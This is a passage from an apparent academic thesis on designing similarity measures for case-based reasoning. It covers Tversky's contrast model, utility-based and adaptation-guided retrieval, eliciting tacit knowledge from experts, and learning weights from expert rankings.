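The first term covers the features that $I$ and $J$ share, the second those that only $I$ has, and the third those that only $J$ has. The function $f$ measures how prominent a set of features is, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are non-negative weights that depend on the task. Shared features raise the score and distinctive features lower it. Unlike the measures in the previous section, the score can fall outside the range 0 to 1.

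For a small example, suppose butchers and surgeons share three features: they cut flesh, use sharp knives and wear protective clothing. Butchers have one feature of their own (they keep a shop), and surgeons have three (long training, sterile rooms and the aim of healing). Let $f$ simply count features, and let $a = 1$, $b = 0.8$ and $c = 0.2$. The score for "butchers are like surgeons" is then

$$3 - 0.8 \cdot 1 - 0.2 \cdot 3 = 1.6$$

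For "surgeons are like butchers", the score is $3 - 0.8 \cdot 3 - 0.2 \cdot 1 = 0.4$. The two scores differ because $b$ is larger than $c$. Tversky proposed that people focus on the subject of the sentence, so its distinctive features count for more. If $b$ and $c$ were equal, the two scores would be equal too.

A developer can use the same weights to decide which mismatches matter in retrieval. If $I$ is the query and $J$ the stored case, setting $c$ to 0 keeps anything extra in the case from lowering the similarity score. The workflow measure that gives a plain cheese sandwich a perfect match with a ham and cheese one also ignores extras in the stored case.

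A mathematical distance must satisfy symmetry, the triangle inequality and minimality. Minimality means that every object is at distance 0 from itself and no distance is less than 0. Tversky collected evidence against all three conditions, but Hahn and Chater find the evidence stronger against some than others.

- Against minimality, there are recognition experiments in which people identified an object as some other object more often than as itself. Hahn and Chater reply that this only shows that the rate of such answers is not a direct measure of similarity.
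- Tversky and Gati reported a violation of the triangle inequality in 1982. The condition is difficult to test, however, and Hahn and Chater could not say how common violations are.
- Symmetry has the clearest evidence against it. Several experiments found that people rate "a is similar to b" differently from "b is similar to a". But the differences were fairly small, and a geometric model can reproduce them if its weights are allowed to change with the direction of the comparison.

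Asymmetry between I and J is therefore a manageable problem for case-based systems. A developer who thinks direction matters can write an asymmetric function, as Stahl did for prices. Hahn and Chater suggest that when direction matters only slightly, a symmetric measure may be close enough, even if it is false.

**The effect of context.** Tversky also found that the weight of a feature depends on which other objects we are considering. Being real doesn't help us group mammals, because all of them are real. If we add Pegasus, unicorns and mermaids to the set, being real becomes an important feature.

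Suppose the SupportPrim PT case base had an attribute for whether the patient has muscle or joint pain. All its patients do, so the attribute would add the same amount to every similarity score, and its weight could not affect the ranking. If somebody later added patients from a general practice, some of whom had no such pain, the weight would start to affect the ranking, even though nobody had had a reason to check it.

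Another finding, by Goldstone, Medin and Gentner, conflicts more directly with the weighted sum. They showed people geometric figures that could share attributes, such as a colour or a shape, or relations between their parts. Changing a given attribute affected judged similarity more when the figures already had many attributes in common, and less when most of what they shared was relations. In a weighted sum with fixed weights, a change in one local similarity has the same effect whatever else matches.

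There are good reasons not to build all of this into a measure straight away. The experiments mostly used simple, artificial materials, and nobody knew how large the effects would be for real legal or medical cases. In their own experiments, Hahn and Chater cut each legal case to a few lines, because people have to read and understand a realistic case before they can compare it with another. They also note that human judgement is the standard in law but not in every field. If replacing a part fixes a steam turbine, it doesn't matter whether an engineer would have called the old and new faults similar.

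Still, the findings matter if the developer plans to base the measure on people's judgments. An expert who compares patient A with patient B might give a different answer when comparing B with A, or when the engineer adds a third patient to the comparison. Neither kind of model explains how people choose the features, so Goodman's problem remains.

### Similarity is a guess about usefulness

The purpose of retrieval is to find a case that will help, so even a perfect copy of human similarity judgements might not retrieve the right cases. Stahl therefore treats a similarity measure as an estimate of utility, meaning how useful the case will turn out to be. Nobody knows this at the time of retrieval. A physiotherapist, for example, finds out whether a past patient's plan was worth copying only after the new patient has tried it.

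Stahl, in *Learning Similarity Measures*, writes down what an ideal measure would have to approximate. In slightly simplified notation:

$$sim(q,c) \approx u\big(s,\; o(q, a(q,c))\big)$$

The adaptation function $a$ changes the stored case $c$ to fit the query $q$. The output function $o$ turns the result into what the user receives, such as a treatment plan. The utility function $u$ gives the value of that output in the actual situation $s$. So to write the ideal measure, a developer would have to know how the system adapts cases, how it presents them and what makes the result valuable. That last kind of knowledge usually exists only informally, in the heads of the system's users. According to Stahl, the measure is in practice only a more or less well-informed heuristic.

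Another gap between $s$ and $q$ arises when the query leaves out something relevant. Two patients may have identical descriptions but need different treatments, and no function of the query and the case can then be right for both. Stahl suggests that it then makes more sense to read the similarity as the probability that the case will be as useful as possible, given what the query contains.

The right measure also depends on what the system needs the estimate for. Suppose three cases have true utilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and a measure gives them similarities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. This measure separates the two useful cases from the useless one but puts the wrong case first, so it would suit a physiotherapist who reads the top two but not a program that automatically copies the top one. A second measure that returned 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would get the order right, but someone who read the numbers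 as utilities would think that none of the cases was much use. Stahl lists four different requirements: finding the best case, separating useful from useless cases, ranking the best ones correctly and estimating their actual utility. A developer has to decide which of them the application needs.

Some applications make sense only on the utility view. A customer may ask for a computer "suited for video processing", while the shop's cases list components such as a 200-gigabyte hard disk. The request and the disk don't resemble each other in any ordinary sense. The shop wants to know how well the product would serve the customer.

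### When the closest case is harder to adapt

Even when every attribute is relevant, the most similar case may not be the most useful, because a less similar one can be easier to adapt. For example, a company may need a program to drive a two-speed vehicle forwards to a loading station. One stored program makes the same trip with a one-speed vehicle. Another drives a two-speed vehicle, but backwards, to a different station and with a different load. The first program differs from the request on one attribute and the second on three, so a measure that counts matching attributes ranks the first higher.

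However, direction, station and load may just be values that a programmer can replace in a minute. Going from one speed to two requires new steps, because the vehicle has to slow down at the right point before it stops. The second program is then less similar but easier to reuse. A developer could give the number of speeds a very high weight, but that weight would reflect which changes are difficult. If somebody later wrote a rule that converted one-speed programs automatically, the weight would be wrong even though the vehicles had not changed.

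Smyth and Keane, in *Experiments in Adaptation-Guided Retrieval in Case-Based Design*, tackled this problem in Déjà Vu, a system for designing software. They argue that the best case is generally the one that is easiest to adapt, since adaptation often takes a lot of effort, and that standard systems assume without justification that this is also the most similar case. Their alternative, adaptation-guided retrieval, uses adaptation knowledge before choosing a case, so that it can favour those that are easy to adapt. In their experiments, this was more accurate than standard retrieval, worked well with large case bases and made problem-solving more efficient overall.

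A fixed similarity measure can become out of date if a system learns new ways to adapt cases, because the easiest case to adapt may change. Leake and colleagues (1997), in *Case-Based Similarity Assessment*, studied a planning system that learned both new plans and new adaptations. They linked its similarity judgements directly to its library of adaptations, which improved its choice of cases and increased the benefit of the adaptations it had learned.

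The problem persists in more recent work. Leake and Ye's *Learning to Improve Efficiency for Adaptation Paths* describes ROAD, which connects a case to a new problem through a chain of adaptations. ROAD uses similarity to guide the search for a chain, but also has a "reset" mechanism for when similarity fails to predict which cases can be adapted.

All of these methods require adaptation knowledge that a program can use. SupportPrim PT has none, so its developers would have to adjust the weights by hand if they wanted to favor cases that are easier to adapt.

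### The right weights depend on the rest of the system

An attribute's importance can depend on the values of other attributes. Hahn and Chater mention a contract dispute in which one party has paid by cheque. The cheque is evidence that this party meant to keep the contract, but it is weak evidence if the chequebook was stolen. Ashley and Rissland, who worked on HYPO, thought such interactions were a good reason to avoid numerical weights in law altogether. They argued that lawyers don't assign numbers to the factors in a case, and that a factor that is usually minor can be decisive in some combinations.

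Hahn and Chater answer that this rules out only fixed weights. They add that people in psychological experiments can't state their weights either, yet models with numerical weights fit their judgements well. I think this only partly reassures a developer, because Hahn and Chater also admit that they have little idea how weights could adjust to each situation. Giving every stored case its own weights would allow some flexibility, but for SupportPrim PT it would mean choosing 105 × 29 = 3,045 weights.

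The right weights also depend on the other knowledge containers. Ganesan and Chakraborti (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Knowledge Tradeoffs in Case-Based Reasoning*, built an artificial case base that shows this. Each of its 27 cases has three attributes, A, B and C, with values from 1 to 3, and the solution is $6A + 3B + C$. The system must predict the solution from stored cases, without this formula.

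The correct solution for the query (2, 1, 1) is 16. The stored case (1, 1, 1) differs from it by one step on A and has the solution 10. The case (1, 3, 1) differs by one step on A and two on B, but its solution is also 16, because the effects of the two differences cancel out. If the system copies solutions, the more distant case is therefore the better one to retrieve. No choice of weights can rank (1, 3, 1) first, since it matches the query no better than (1, 1, 1) on any attribute and worse on B.

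The developer can fix this outside the similarity measure, though. One option is to add a virtual attribute $X = 6A + 3B$ to the vocabulary, which gives the query and the distant case $X = 15$ and the near case $X = 9$. Another is to write an adaptation rule that adds 6 for each missing step of A, which turns the near case's 10 into 16. A third is to store more cases so that a better match is available.

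Ganesan and Chakraborti compare such repairs by the size of the footprint, a minimal set of cases that can solve as many problems as the whole case base. They count a problem as solved if the prediction is within 10% of the correct answer. A small footprint means the other containers hold a lot of useful knowledge. The table shows the average footprint size for four sets of weights, each combined with no adaptation or with one of three increasingly informed adaptation rules.

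| Weights for A, B, C | No adaptation | Basic rule | Better rule | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 18.0 | 17.4 | 14.6 | 11.0 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 8.6 | 8.6 |

Without adaptation, equal weights need about 18 cases to perform as well as the formula's own weights do with 9.4. A team with poor weights and many cases can therefore build a system that solves as many problems as one with good weights and few cases. The best adaptation rule also makes up most of the difference, reducing the number of cases that equal weights need to 11.0. Without adaptation, the weights 3, 2, 1 perform exactly as well as 6, 3, 1, so a developer could not tell from this test which of the two matches the formula.

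A good vocabulary can also compensate for bad weights. On a standard set of 150 iris flowers, where the task is to name the species, Ganesan and Chakraborti found that petal measurements matter most. Weights that used only the petals gave a footprint of 57 cases, while weights that ignored the petals gave 87. They then added two yes-or-no questions about the petals that identify the species of the easy flowers before retrieval starts. With these questions, the footprint for the weights that ignored the petals fell to 43 cases, which is smaller than the footprint for petal-only weights without the questions.

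Adding knowledge to every container does not always give the best result. In one test, the task was to predict the fuel consumption of 392 cars to within 5%. Without adaptation, emphasising how heavy a car is gave a slightly worse footprint than equal weights (309 against 304). With an adaptation rule, the same emphasis gave the best footprint of all, 291, while a supposedly richer measure that also emphasised engine displacement gave 298.

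The results for Boston house prices showed the reverse. Weights based on knowledge of the housing market reduced the footprint slightly, from 413 to 405, when there were no adaptation rules. Once the rules were added, equal weights gave the smallest footprint (382, against 389 and 394). These differences are small, and Ganesan and Chakraborti report significance tests only for the artificial data. Still, the results suggest that a developer who tunes the weights before writing the adaptation rules may have to tune the weights again.

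Ganesan and Chakraborti also added noise to the artificial cases, so that the solutions followed the formula less closely. General knowledge in the weights and rules replaced fewer cases as the noise rose from 1% to 10%, and also when the user demanded more exact predictions. The effect of noise is unfortunate because people often choose case-based reasoning for subjects without a reliable theory.

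### Why mistakes in a measure are hard to find

These trade-offs make it hard to test a similarity measure on its own. A common check is the leave-one-out test, in which the developer removes one case, uses it as a query and sees whether the system reproduces its known solution. Stahl objects in *Approximation of Utility Functions by Learning Similarity Measures* that this measures the performance of the whole system, which also depends on the quality of the case data, among other things. A good result may therefore be weak evidence that the measure is good, and the developer can't tell from a bad result what to fix.

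Stahl attributes part of the difficulty to how developers build similarity measures. They define one weight, table or curve at a time and rarely check systematically whether the combined measure ranks whole cases sensibly. A mistake in one entry of a large similarity table is hard to notice. Experts could instead rank whole cases by usefulness, which doesn't require them to explain their reasons.

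Grewenig, Zeyen and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Support Potentials in the Development of Case-Based Reasoning Applications*, also note that weak retrieval is often hard to distinguish from weak adaptation. They surveyed the research community through the mailing list of its main conference. The 22 respondents rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how difficult ten development steps are for domain experts with no knowledge engineering experience. Capturing adaptation knowledge ranked hardest, with 77% of respondents giving it a 4 or 5, followed by designing similarity measures and weights, with 68%. If Stahl is right that an ideal measure has to take adaptation into account, designing one depends partly on capturing adaptation knowledge.

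The survey is small, and 16 of the 22 respondents were academic researchers. They were estimating how hard other people would find the work, not answering as domain experts, although 15 of them had built applications with such experts. A physician or technician might give different answers, and the ratings don't distinguish between simple and complicated applications. Grewenig and colleagues call for a larger survey with more direct input from domain experts.

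The respondents rated defining a case's attributes among the easiest steps for experts. But when Grewenig and colleagues asked those with practical experience what had been most challenging about working with experts, the most common answer was finding a common vocabulary, with six mentions. Explaining case-based reasoning and the idea of similarity had three. Listing attributes may be easy for an expert working alone but much harder when the expert and the engineer have to agree on what the attributes mean.

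## How do engineers draw unstated knowledge out of experts?

When an expert and an engineer disagree about what an attribute means, they can usually settle it by talking. But talking may not bring out everything the expert relies on when judging two cases to be alike. Some of this knowledge is implicit only because nobody has asked for it. A physiotherapist who has never considered whether six active days a week differ from seven could answer immediately. But an experienced physician may see at a glance that a patient is seriously ill and be unable to say which signs led to that judgment, even when asked.

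Tacit knowledge is implicit knowledge that an expert cannot state in full, however good the questions are. The engineer therefore has to infer it from what the expert does, for example by collecting judgements about particular cases. A better interview may be enough for implicit knowledge that is unstated only because nobody has asked about it.

### Can people put tacit knowledge into words?

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the observation that "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist knows how to keep a bicycle upright but usually can't explain how, and may even have a wrong theory about it.

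Polanyi explains this with two kinds of awareness. A batsman attends to the ball, which Polanyi calls focal awareness, while relying on the feel of the bat, which he calls subsidiary awareness. A batsman who looks at the bat instead misses the stroke, because nobody can rely on something and inspect it at the same time.

He thought the same was true of diagnosis. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they have to learn to recognise the disease at the bedside. Recognising a face is similar. The British police used a file of 550 facial characteristics to help witnesses put together a likeness, but the resulting picture was still only one clue among others.

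Polanyi accepted that studies of movement can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, which may help with training. But he held that such studies are always incomplete, because the learner still has to discover how to coordinate those acts. In a similarity measure, the attributes correspond to the individual acts, and the weights and combining function correspond to their coordination. If Polanyi is right, interviews should work better for the attributes than for the weights.

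The management theorist Ikujiro Nonaka is more optimistic. He argues that tacit and explicit knowledge lie on a continuum and that people can convert one into the other. Nonaka and von Krogh (2009), in *Tacit Knowledge and Knowledge Conversion*, defend the theory and discuss one of its main examples. The Japanese company Matsushita wanted to build a bread-making machine but couldn't get it to handle the dough properly. An engineer named Tanaka worked alongside the master baker of a luxury hotel and came up with the idea of a "twisting stretch". Her team then built a machine that imitated the movement.

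Ribeiro and Collins (2007) deny that Tanaka converted any tacit knowledge. According to Nonaka and von Krogh, Ribeiro and Collins concluded that the baker's tacit knowledge was not put into words or built into the machine. Tsoukas (2002), in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?*, argues more generally that Nonaka misread Polanyi. The rule that keeps a cyclist upright can be written down: for a given angle of imbalance, the curvature of each turn is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Knowing this rule hardly helps anyone to ride. Tsoukas holds that tacit knowledge shows only in what people do. Gourlay, in *Conceptualizing knowledge creation*, adds that the evidence for conversion has simpler explanations.

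The two sides are closer than they sound. Nonaka and von Krogh accept that most details of an individual's skills are inaccessible to consciousness, and Tsoukas accepts that people can talk usefully about their skills, as long as the talk draws their attention to distinctions they had missed. Both sides could probably agree to an engineer showing a physiotherapist a surprising ranking and asking what is wrong with it.

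The bread machine example also suggests that developers can go ahead without settling the argument, since the machine can knead dough without containing what the baker knew. Similarly, a set of weights may reproduce most of an expert's rankings without describing how the expert thinks. An expert's agreement that the weights look right is therefore weak evidence, and the engineer has to test the measure on cases. Good results on familiar cases may not carry over to unusual ones, because the formula and the expert may produce the same rankings in different ways.

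### Do people know what they rely on?

An engineer who simply asks experts for weights assumes they know which attributes influence them and by how much. Polanyi describes an experiment by Lazarus and McCleary that casts doubt on the first assumption. They briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. People soon began to anticipate the shock when they saw those syllables, but when asked which syllables preceded it, they named the wrong ones.

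The experiment used nonsense syllables, which are very different from medical cases, and it examined which cues people use, not how much weight they give each one. To study weights, psychologists ask someone to judge many cases, fit a formula to the judgements and compare the fitted weights with the weights the person states. They often find that people overstate the influence of minor factors and understate how much they rely on a few major ones.

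Overstating the weights of minor attributes would distort a similarity measure. Suppose a physician's judgements depend almost entirely on two attributes out of ten, but she states a weight of 0.2 for each of those two and 0.075 for each of the other eight. The eight minor attributes then hold 60% of the total weight, and a past patient who matches on all of them can outrank one who matches on the two she relies on. She would still be right that those two matter most. Such overstatement would also help explain the trouble with exact weights that Stahl observed in experts.

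### The bottleneck that cases were supposed to remove

Developers had trouble getting knowledge out of experts long before anyone asked for similarity weights. Classic expert systems relied on an explicit model of the subject, often a set of rules, which engineers had to obtain from experts. *Case-based reasoning: A review* (Watson and Marir, 1994) cites a British government survey that found over 2,000 knowledge-based systems in commercial operation. But eliciting the knowledge was very difficult, a problem now usually called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, and building a system often took many person-years.

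Case-based reasoning promised a way to capture what experts know without asking them for general rules. Watson and Marir write that elicitation becomes "a task of gathering case histories". A technician who can't give a general rule for when pumps fail can still describe what happened to the last one and what fixed it, and often someone has already written this down.

Gathering the histories can be hard. *Knowledge Modeling with the Open Source Tool myCBR* (Bach, Sauer and colleagues, 2014) describes a project that used service reports from a machine manufacturer. The reports contained machine data, observations and sometimes long exchanges between a field technician and customer support. These exchanges usually reached a solution, but nobody had marked it, and the topics covered depended on the technician and on what support had asked. The developers couldn't use the reports as cases, so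 they had to create separate cases containing only the relevant information.

The similarity measure then brings back part of the bottleneck. Watson and Marir themselves say that choosing the weights is the biggest problem in retrieving cases by a weighted sum. Stahl goes further, saying that knowledge-intensive measures often go unused in commercial applications because the knowledge they need is hard to acquire. The technician no longer has to explain why pumps fail, but does have to say in general terms when two pump failures are alike. This is still an easier request, because a system with a rough measure can retrieve something useful, while one missing half its rules may reach no conclusion.

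### Building a measure by hand

myCBR is a free program for building similarity measures. Its modelling screen shows the attributes of a case on the left, the available similarity functions below them and an editor for the selected function in the middle. Stahl describes a general method, INRECA-II, for the order of work. The developer decides on the basic properties of each local function, such as whether it should be symmetric, then defines the functions and finally combines them with weights. As he points out, the method doesn't explain how to get the necessary knowledge from the expert. Several projects that used myCBR give a better idea of how this works.

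The expert and the engineer start by agreeing on a vocabulary. For the service reports, the developers extracted all the nouns, organised them into attribute values, imported them into myCBR and discussed them with the experts. myCBR displayed the terms as trees of categories, so the experts could object to a term or its place in the tree. After four sessions, the vocabulary and the case format were ready for a prototype.

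In another project, which recommended ways of mixing sound, the developers had to represent amounts. Percentages from 0 to 100 were the obvious choice, but the audio engineers explained that people in a mixing session are far more likely to ask for "a touch" of something than for 17% more. So the developers kept the percentages and added a taxonomy of amount words.

Next, they choose the attributes. For each one, the expert sees a name, a data type and a range of permitted values. A system for selecting gold ore treatments had 53 attributes, mostly describing the ore and its minerals, but also the climate and terrain of the mine. Even in a hand-built measure, some of the knowledge can come from published research instead of an expert. For SupportPrim PT, Granviken and colleagues started with the research and chose most of their 29 attributes because earlier studies had linked them to how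 patients recover. They added others, such as physical activity, because they might affect the choice of treatment.

The third step is to define a local similarity function for each attribute. For numeric attributes, myCBR offers ready-made functions, such as a single step or a polynomial curve, which the expert can inspect as a graph. For symbolic attributes, the expert fills in a similarity table or arranges the values in a tree. The audio developers tried both methods on words that describe the character of a sound. They found no significant difference in retrieval performance, but the audio engineers found the trees easier and more intuitive to use. This makes sense, since a tree requires far fewer decisions than a table.

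For SupportPrim PT, Granviken and colleagues based many of the local functions on the minimal clinically important difference, the smallest difference that matters to a patient. On the pain scale they used, this is about two points, so patients who rate their pain at 4 and 5 count as fully similar. Where they found no figure in the research, the team decided by consensus.

Engineers then set the weights. The SupportPrim PT team built one version with equal weights, one with weights calculated from data and one with weights from expert knowledge. They chose the expert version to emphasise factors that research had found important across different pain conditions. In myCBR, an expert can adjust the weights directly and run the retrieval again.

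The team tested the weights on 14 patients from five groups with different outlooks for recovery. Some of the researchers had helped define these groups in earlier work. The team revised the weights over several rounds, aiming for each query patient's closest match to come from the same group. The groups gave the team something to check against besides their own impressions, but 14 patients are very few for setting 29 weights.

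Granviken and colleagues also ran a larger test that compared each of the 105 patients with all the others. On a 100-point questionnaire that predicts long-term disability, the most similar patient differed from the query patient by 9.3 points on average. The scores had a standard deviation of 15.6, so two patients picked at random would differ by roughly 17 or 18 points on average if the scores followed a bell curve. The measure seems to find patients with a similar outlook. However, its attributes partly overlap with the questions in the questionnaire, so some agreement was to be expected. The article also gives no figures for the equal-weights version on this test, so a simpler measure might have done about as well.

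### When the expert objects to a ranking

Experts reveal a lot of their knowledge only when they see a ranking that looks wrong. A worked example published by Granviken and colleagues, using five of the attributes, shows what the engineer then has to deal with. The table gives the local similarities of two past patients to the query patient, with the weights in brackets.

| | Mental distress (8) | Expectations (4) | Pain sites (2) | Sleep (4) | Work ability (4) | Global similarity |
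|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| Patient 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.87 |

Suppose a physiotherapist says that Patient 2 should come first. The two patients are equally similar to the query on work ability, so only the other four attributes matter. Patient 2 ranks first if

$$0.2\,w_{distress} > 0.2\,w_{expectations} + 0.2\,w_{sites} + 0.4\,w_{sleep}$$

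The engineer could do this by raising the weight of distress from 8 to above 14 or by lowering the weight of sleep from 4 to below 1. The engineer could also leave the weights alone and change the local function for distress so that Patient 1's similarity on that attribute drops from 0.8 to below 0.65.

All of these changes give the physiotherapist the ranking she wants, but they imply different things about patients. The first makes distress count for more than the other four attributes together, and the second makes sleep almost irrelevant. The engineer therefore has to ask why she objects. Patient 1 has a distress score of 1.8, while Patient 2 and the query patient both have 2.0. If she says she would treat distress at 2.0 but not at 1.8, the local function needs a boundary between those values, and the weights may be fine. If the engineer just raised the weight until the order changed,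 he or she would be attributing to the physiotherapist an opinion she never expressed.

Seeing the model can also get experts more involved in the work. In the service-report project, the experts eventually began to look into the knowledge models themselves. Bach and colleagues, who help develop myCBR, conclude that people with no background in case-based reasoning find its interface intuitive. They base this on their experience in projects, not on a test with users.

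### Asking for judgements instead of numbers

Several techniques avoid asking the expert for weights or similarity values. One is the repertory grid, which the psychologist George Kelly introduced in the 1950s. The engineer shows the expert three cases and asks how two of them are alike but differ from the third. A physiotherapist might answer that two patients expect to recover and the other doesn't. This gives the engineer an attribute with two ends, on which the physiotherapist then rates all the patients. After a dozen such questions, the engineer has a grid of patients and attributes, with the attributes described in the expert's own words. Two attributes with almost the same ratings throughout may describe the same thing.

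Repertory grids are most useful for finding attributes and agreeing on a vocabulary. They give little information about weights, since an expert may repeatedly mention an attribute simply because it is easy to notice.

In a critical-incident interview, the engineer asks about a specific event instead of the expert's usual practice. The psychologist John Flanagan described the technique in 1954, after using it to study pilots. An engineer might ask a physiotherapist about the last patient whose recovery surprised her, including what she noticed, when she noticed it, and what would have led her to choose a different treatment. These questions can bring up details she would leave out of a general description. But people remember dramatic cases better than ordinary ones, and they may describe their reasoning as more orderly than it was.

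Talking to experts can also show that they don't think in terms of separate attributes. *Decision-centered design of a clinical decision support system for acute management* reports that specialists in congenital heart disease described forming a mental picture of a patient's heart. The pictures were not always anatomically precise, but they accurately represented blood flow and how the heart worked. Emergency physicians found this harder and described using sources such as Google to find a generic image. A similarity measure that compared each heart measurement separately might miss how the parts work together, which is what the specialists compare.

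A third technique is to ask experts which of two cases is more similar to a reference case. *Visualization of Clinical Case Similarities in Pediatric Cardiology Using Structured Case Conference* (Schröder, Liehr and colleagues, 2026) presents a web application that asks this about children with heart conditions. The expert sees reports on a reference patient and two others, and chooses the more similar patient or says that neither applies. The application scrolls the reports together, highlights medical terms, and lets the expert compare the reports section by section. Schröder and colleagues plan to use the answers to train a model that finds relevant past patients during case conferences.

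The specialist doesn't have to name an attribute or give a number, so this method can capture judgements that rest on a mental picture. If the developer uses a weighted sum, each choice still provides information about the weights. A physiotherapist who picked Patient 2 over Patient 1 would show the developer that the inequality above holds, even without having seen it. The option to choose neither is also important, because the developer would learn very little from a forced choice between two irrelevant patients.

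Experts can answer only a tiny fraction of the possible questions, however. In a set of 105 patients, each patient can be compared with 5,356 pairs of the others, which makes 562,380 questions. The developer therefore needs an algorithm that can generalise from a small sample of answers. The answers also don't include the expert's reasons. If an expert consistently prefers patients from the same hospital, perhaps because their reports use familiar wording, the developer can't tell from the answers alone whether this was a medical judgement.

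### Ripple-down rules

In another approach, engineers ask experts for reasons, but only about a particular case. Paul Compton and his colleague Jansen proposed ripple-down rules in 1988, after helping to maintain GARVAN-ES1, an expert system that interpreted thyroid tests. They came to believe that experts partly make up their explanations to justify a conclusion, rather than describing how they reached it. An explanation may be good for the case at hand and still fail as a general rule.

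With ripple-down rules, the expert corrects the system one case at a time and never has to write a general rule that covers everything. The system proposes a conclusion for a case. If the conclusion is wrong, the expert gives the right one and points to features of the case that justify it. The system stores the correction as an exception to the rule that produced the wrong conclusion.

For example, a rule may recommend tennis when the weather is sunny and cool. On one such day it is also windy and humid, and the expert says squash would be better. The system adds an exception for wind and humidity, which applies only when the tennis rule has already fired. The exception must not cover any earlier case that the tennis rule got right. If tennis had been the right choice on an earlier windy, humid day, the expert would have to name another feature that distinguishes the two days, such as a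 storm in the forecast.

A ripple-down rule changes the conclusion only in the situation it describes, which makes corrections much safer than they are in a similarity measure. When an engineer raises the weight of distress to repair one ranking in a similarity measure, the change can affect every other ranking in the system, including those the expert has already approved. Developers of similarity measures could borrow part of the ripple-down approach by saving each ranking an expert approves and rechecking them all after every change.

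Ripple-down rules don't replace similarity measures, though, because they produce a conclusion rather than a list of past patients ranked by similarity. They don't help a physiotherapist who wants to see what worked for the five most similar patients. The rules also depend on someone noticing each mistake. The two approaches could work together, with similarity measures used to retrieve cases and rules used to handle known exceptions.

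### What makes the collaboration difficult

The researchers surveyed by Grewenig and colleagues most often named a common vocabulary as the hard part of working with experts, and the projects above suggest why. Vehicle technicians, audio engineers and physicians all have precise ways of talking, but a program needs fixed terms with known relations between them, which experts have rarely had to provide. Experts can also misunderstand similarity. For example, an expert who thinks a score of 0.8 means the treatment has an 80% chance of working will correct the wrong things.

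The survey also suggests that experts do relatively little of the modelling. Respondents who had worked with experts mentioned them providing data and knowledge 11 times, testing and evaluating five times, and modelling three times. In most of these projects, someone else probably turned what the expert said into functions and weights.

Grewenig and colleagues asked which kinds of software support would be useful to experts, and respondents rated interactive tuning with immediate feedback highest. With this kind of tuning, the expert moves a slider for a weight and sees at once how the ranking changes. On a scale from 1 to 5, 68% of respondents gave it a 4 or 5, and only 5% gave it a 1 or 2. Weights suggested by AI got a 4 or 5 from 45%. These ratings, too, come mostly from researchers, not experts. Still, the result fits what Tsoukas says about skills, because a changing ranking gives experts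 something to react to and may draw their attention to distinctions they had not put into words.

A slider also carries the risk that an expert will keep moving it until one familiar query looks right, without seeing what happens to the others. The preview would be more useful if it covered a varied set of queries.

### What hand-building does badly, and what it does well

Stahl calls the usual procedure bottom-up, because the developer assembles the measure from many small pieces of knowledge and hopes the whole will rank cases well. He had already criticised this in *Defining Similarity Measures* (2002), where he proposed having a program learn the measure instead. He gives several reasons besides the difficulty of spotting mistakes.

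Drawing this knowledge out of experts is slow, especially when an attribute needs a full similarity table. The expert may be unavailable or too expensive, and the detailed knowledge may not exist if the subject is poorly understood. Most experts also describe what they know in ordinary language, so the project has to pay for an engineer who can translate it into similarity measures.

Developers usually do all this once, before the system is used, and then assume that the measure will stay valid, even though treatments, products and customers change. Some knowledge isn't available at the start. An online shop can't ask its future customers how much they will care about price, and learns this only when they use the system. Sometimes the knowledge exists in another form, such as a set of adaptation rules, and somebody has to analyse the rules by hand to find which cases they make easy to reuse.

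These are good reasons to look for alternatives, but they apply less to some projects than to others. The SupportPrim PT team had little data for estimating weights but a large body of research on what affects recovery. Building the measure by hand let them use that research directly. It also gave them reasons that other physiotherapists can dispute.

Building a similarity measure by hand also works well for capturing isolated facts. Ore that contains gold grains larger than 15 micrometres needs no further treatment, and the developers of the gold ore system could write this into the measure as soon as an expert mentioned it. Their case base had only about 25 cases, which might not have included enough coarse-grained ore for an algorithm to find the threshold. Bach and colleagues report that the developers considered it very important to be able to add such facts directly, and that experts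 found the retrieved cases satisfactory.

Even a clear statement from an expert can change meaning when developers encode it in a similarity measure. In the same project, clay in the ore ruled out certain treatments. The developers represented this by giving the clay attribute more weight in a weighted sum, but good matches on other attributes can still make up for a mismatch on clay, so the sum expresses the expert's prohibition only as a strong preference.

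## Can a measure be learned from experts' rankings of cases?

An expert who knows that clay rules out a treatment can object when the system ranks a case with that treatment first, even without knowing how the weighted sum works. Stahl's learning method uses such judgements. The system retrieves some cases for a query, and the expert ranks them by usefulness. An algorithm then adjusts the weights and local similarity functions until the system's ranking agrees with the expert's as closely as possible. Stahl calls this defining a measure top-down, because the expert specifies only the ranking and leaves the weights and functions to the algorithm.

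### What the expert has to supply

Utility feedback, a judgement of how useful the retrieved cases are, can be more or less precise. In Stahl's example, a customer with a family can easily say that an estate car would be more useful than a tiny Smart, but would struggle to say that it is twice as useful or that its usefulness is 0.8. Stahl therefore works mainly with ordinal feedback, in which the expert says only which of two cases is more useful, or that there is no noticeable difference. In *Learning Similarity Measures*, Stahl adds that these comparisons are enough if the system only has to rank cases. If users are to read the scores as estimates of usefulness, the feedback has to include absolute values.

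Sometimes an expert can only offer comparisons. A European project called FIORES-II classified designs for cars, bottles and vases by their aesthetic character, such as sporty or elegant. The similarity measure had to work with mathematical descriptions of the shapes. Designers could easily compare two designs from pictures, but they usually had trouble saying which parameters made a shape look elegant.

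However, ranking cases is not always less work than stating weights. If an expert must read two long patient records for each comparison, a few hundred comparisons may take longer than filling in the similarity tables. Stahl admits that it is hard to predict how many comparisons a project will need. He also advises against showing people many cases at once, because the differences become too small to notice. But shorter lists require the expert to rank cases for more queries.

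### Measuring the error in a ranking

For each query $q$, the expert's ranking forms one training example:

$$TE(q) = \big((c_1, u_1), (c_2, u_2), \dots, (c_n, u_n)\big), \qquad u_1 \ge u_2 \ge \dots \ge u_n$$

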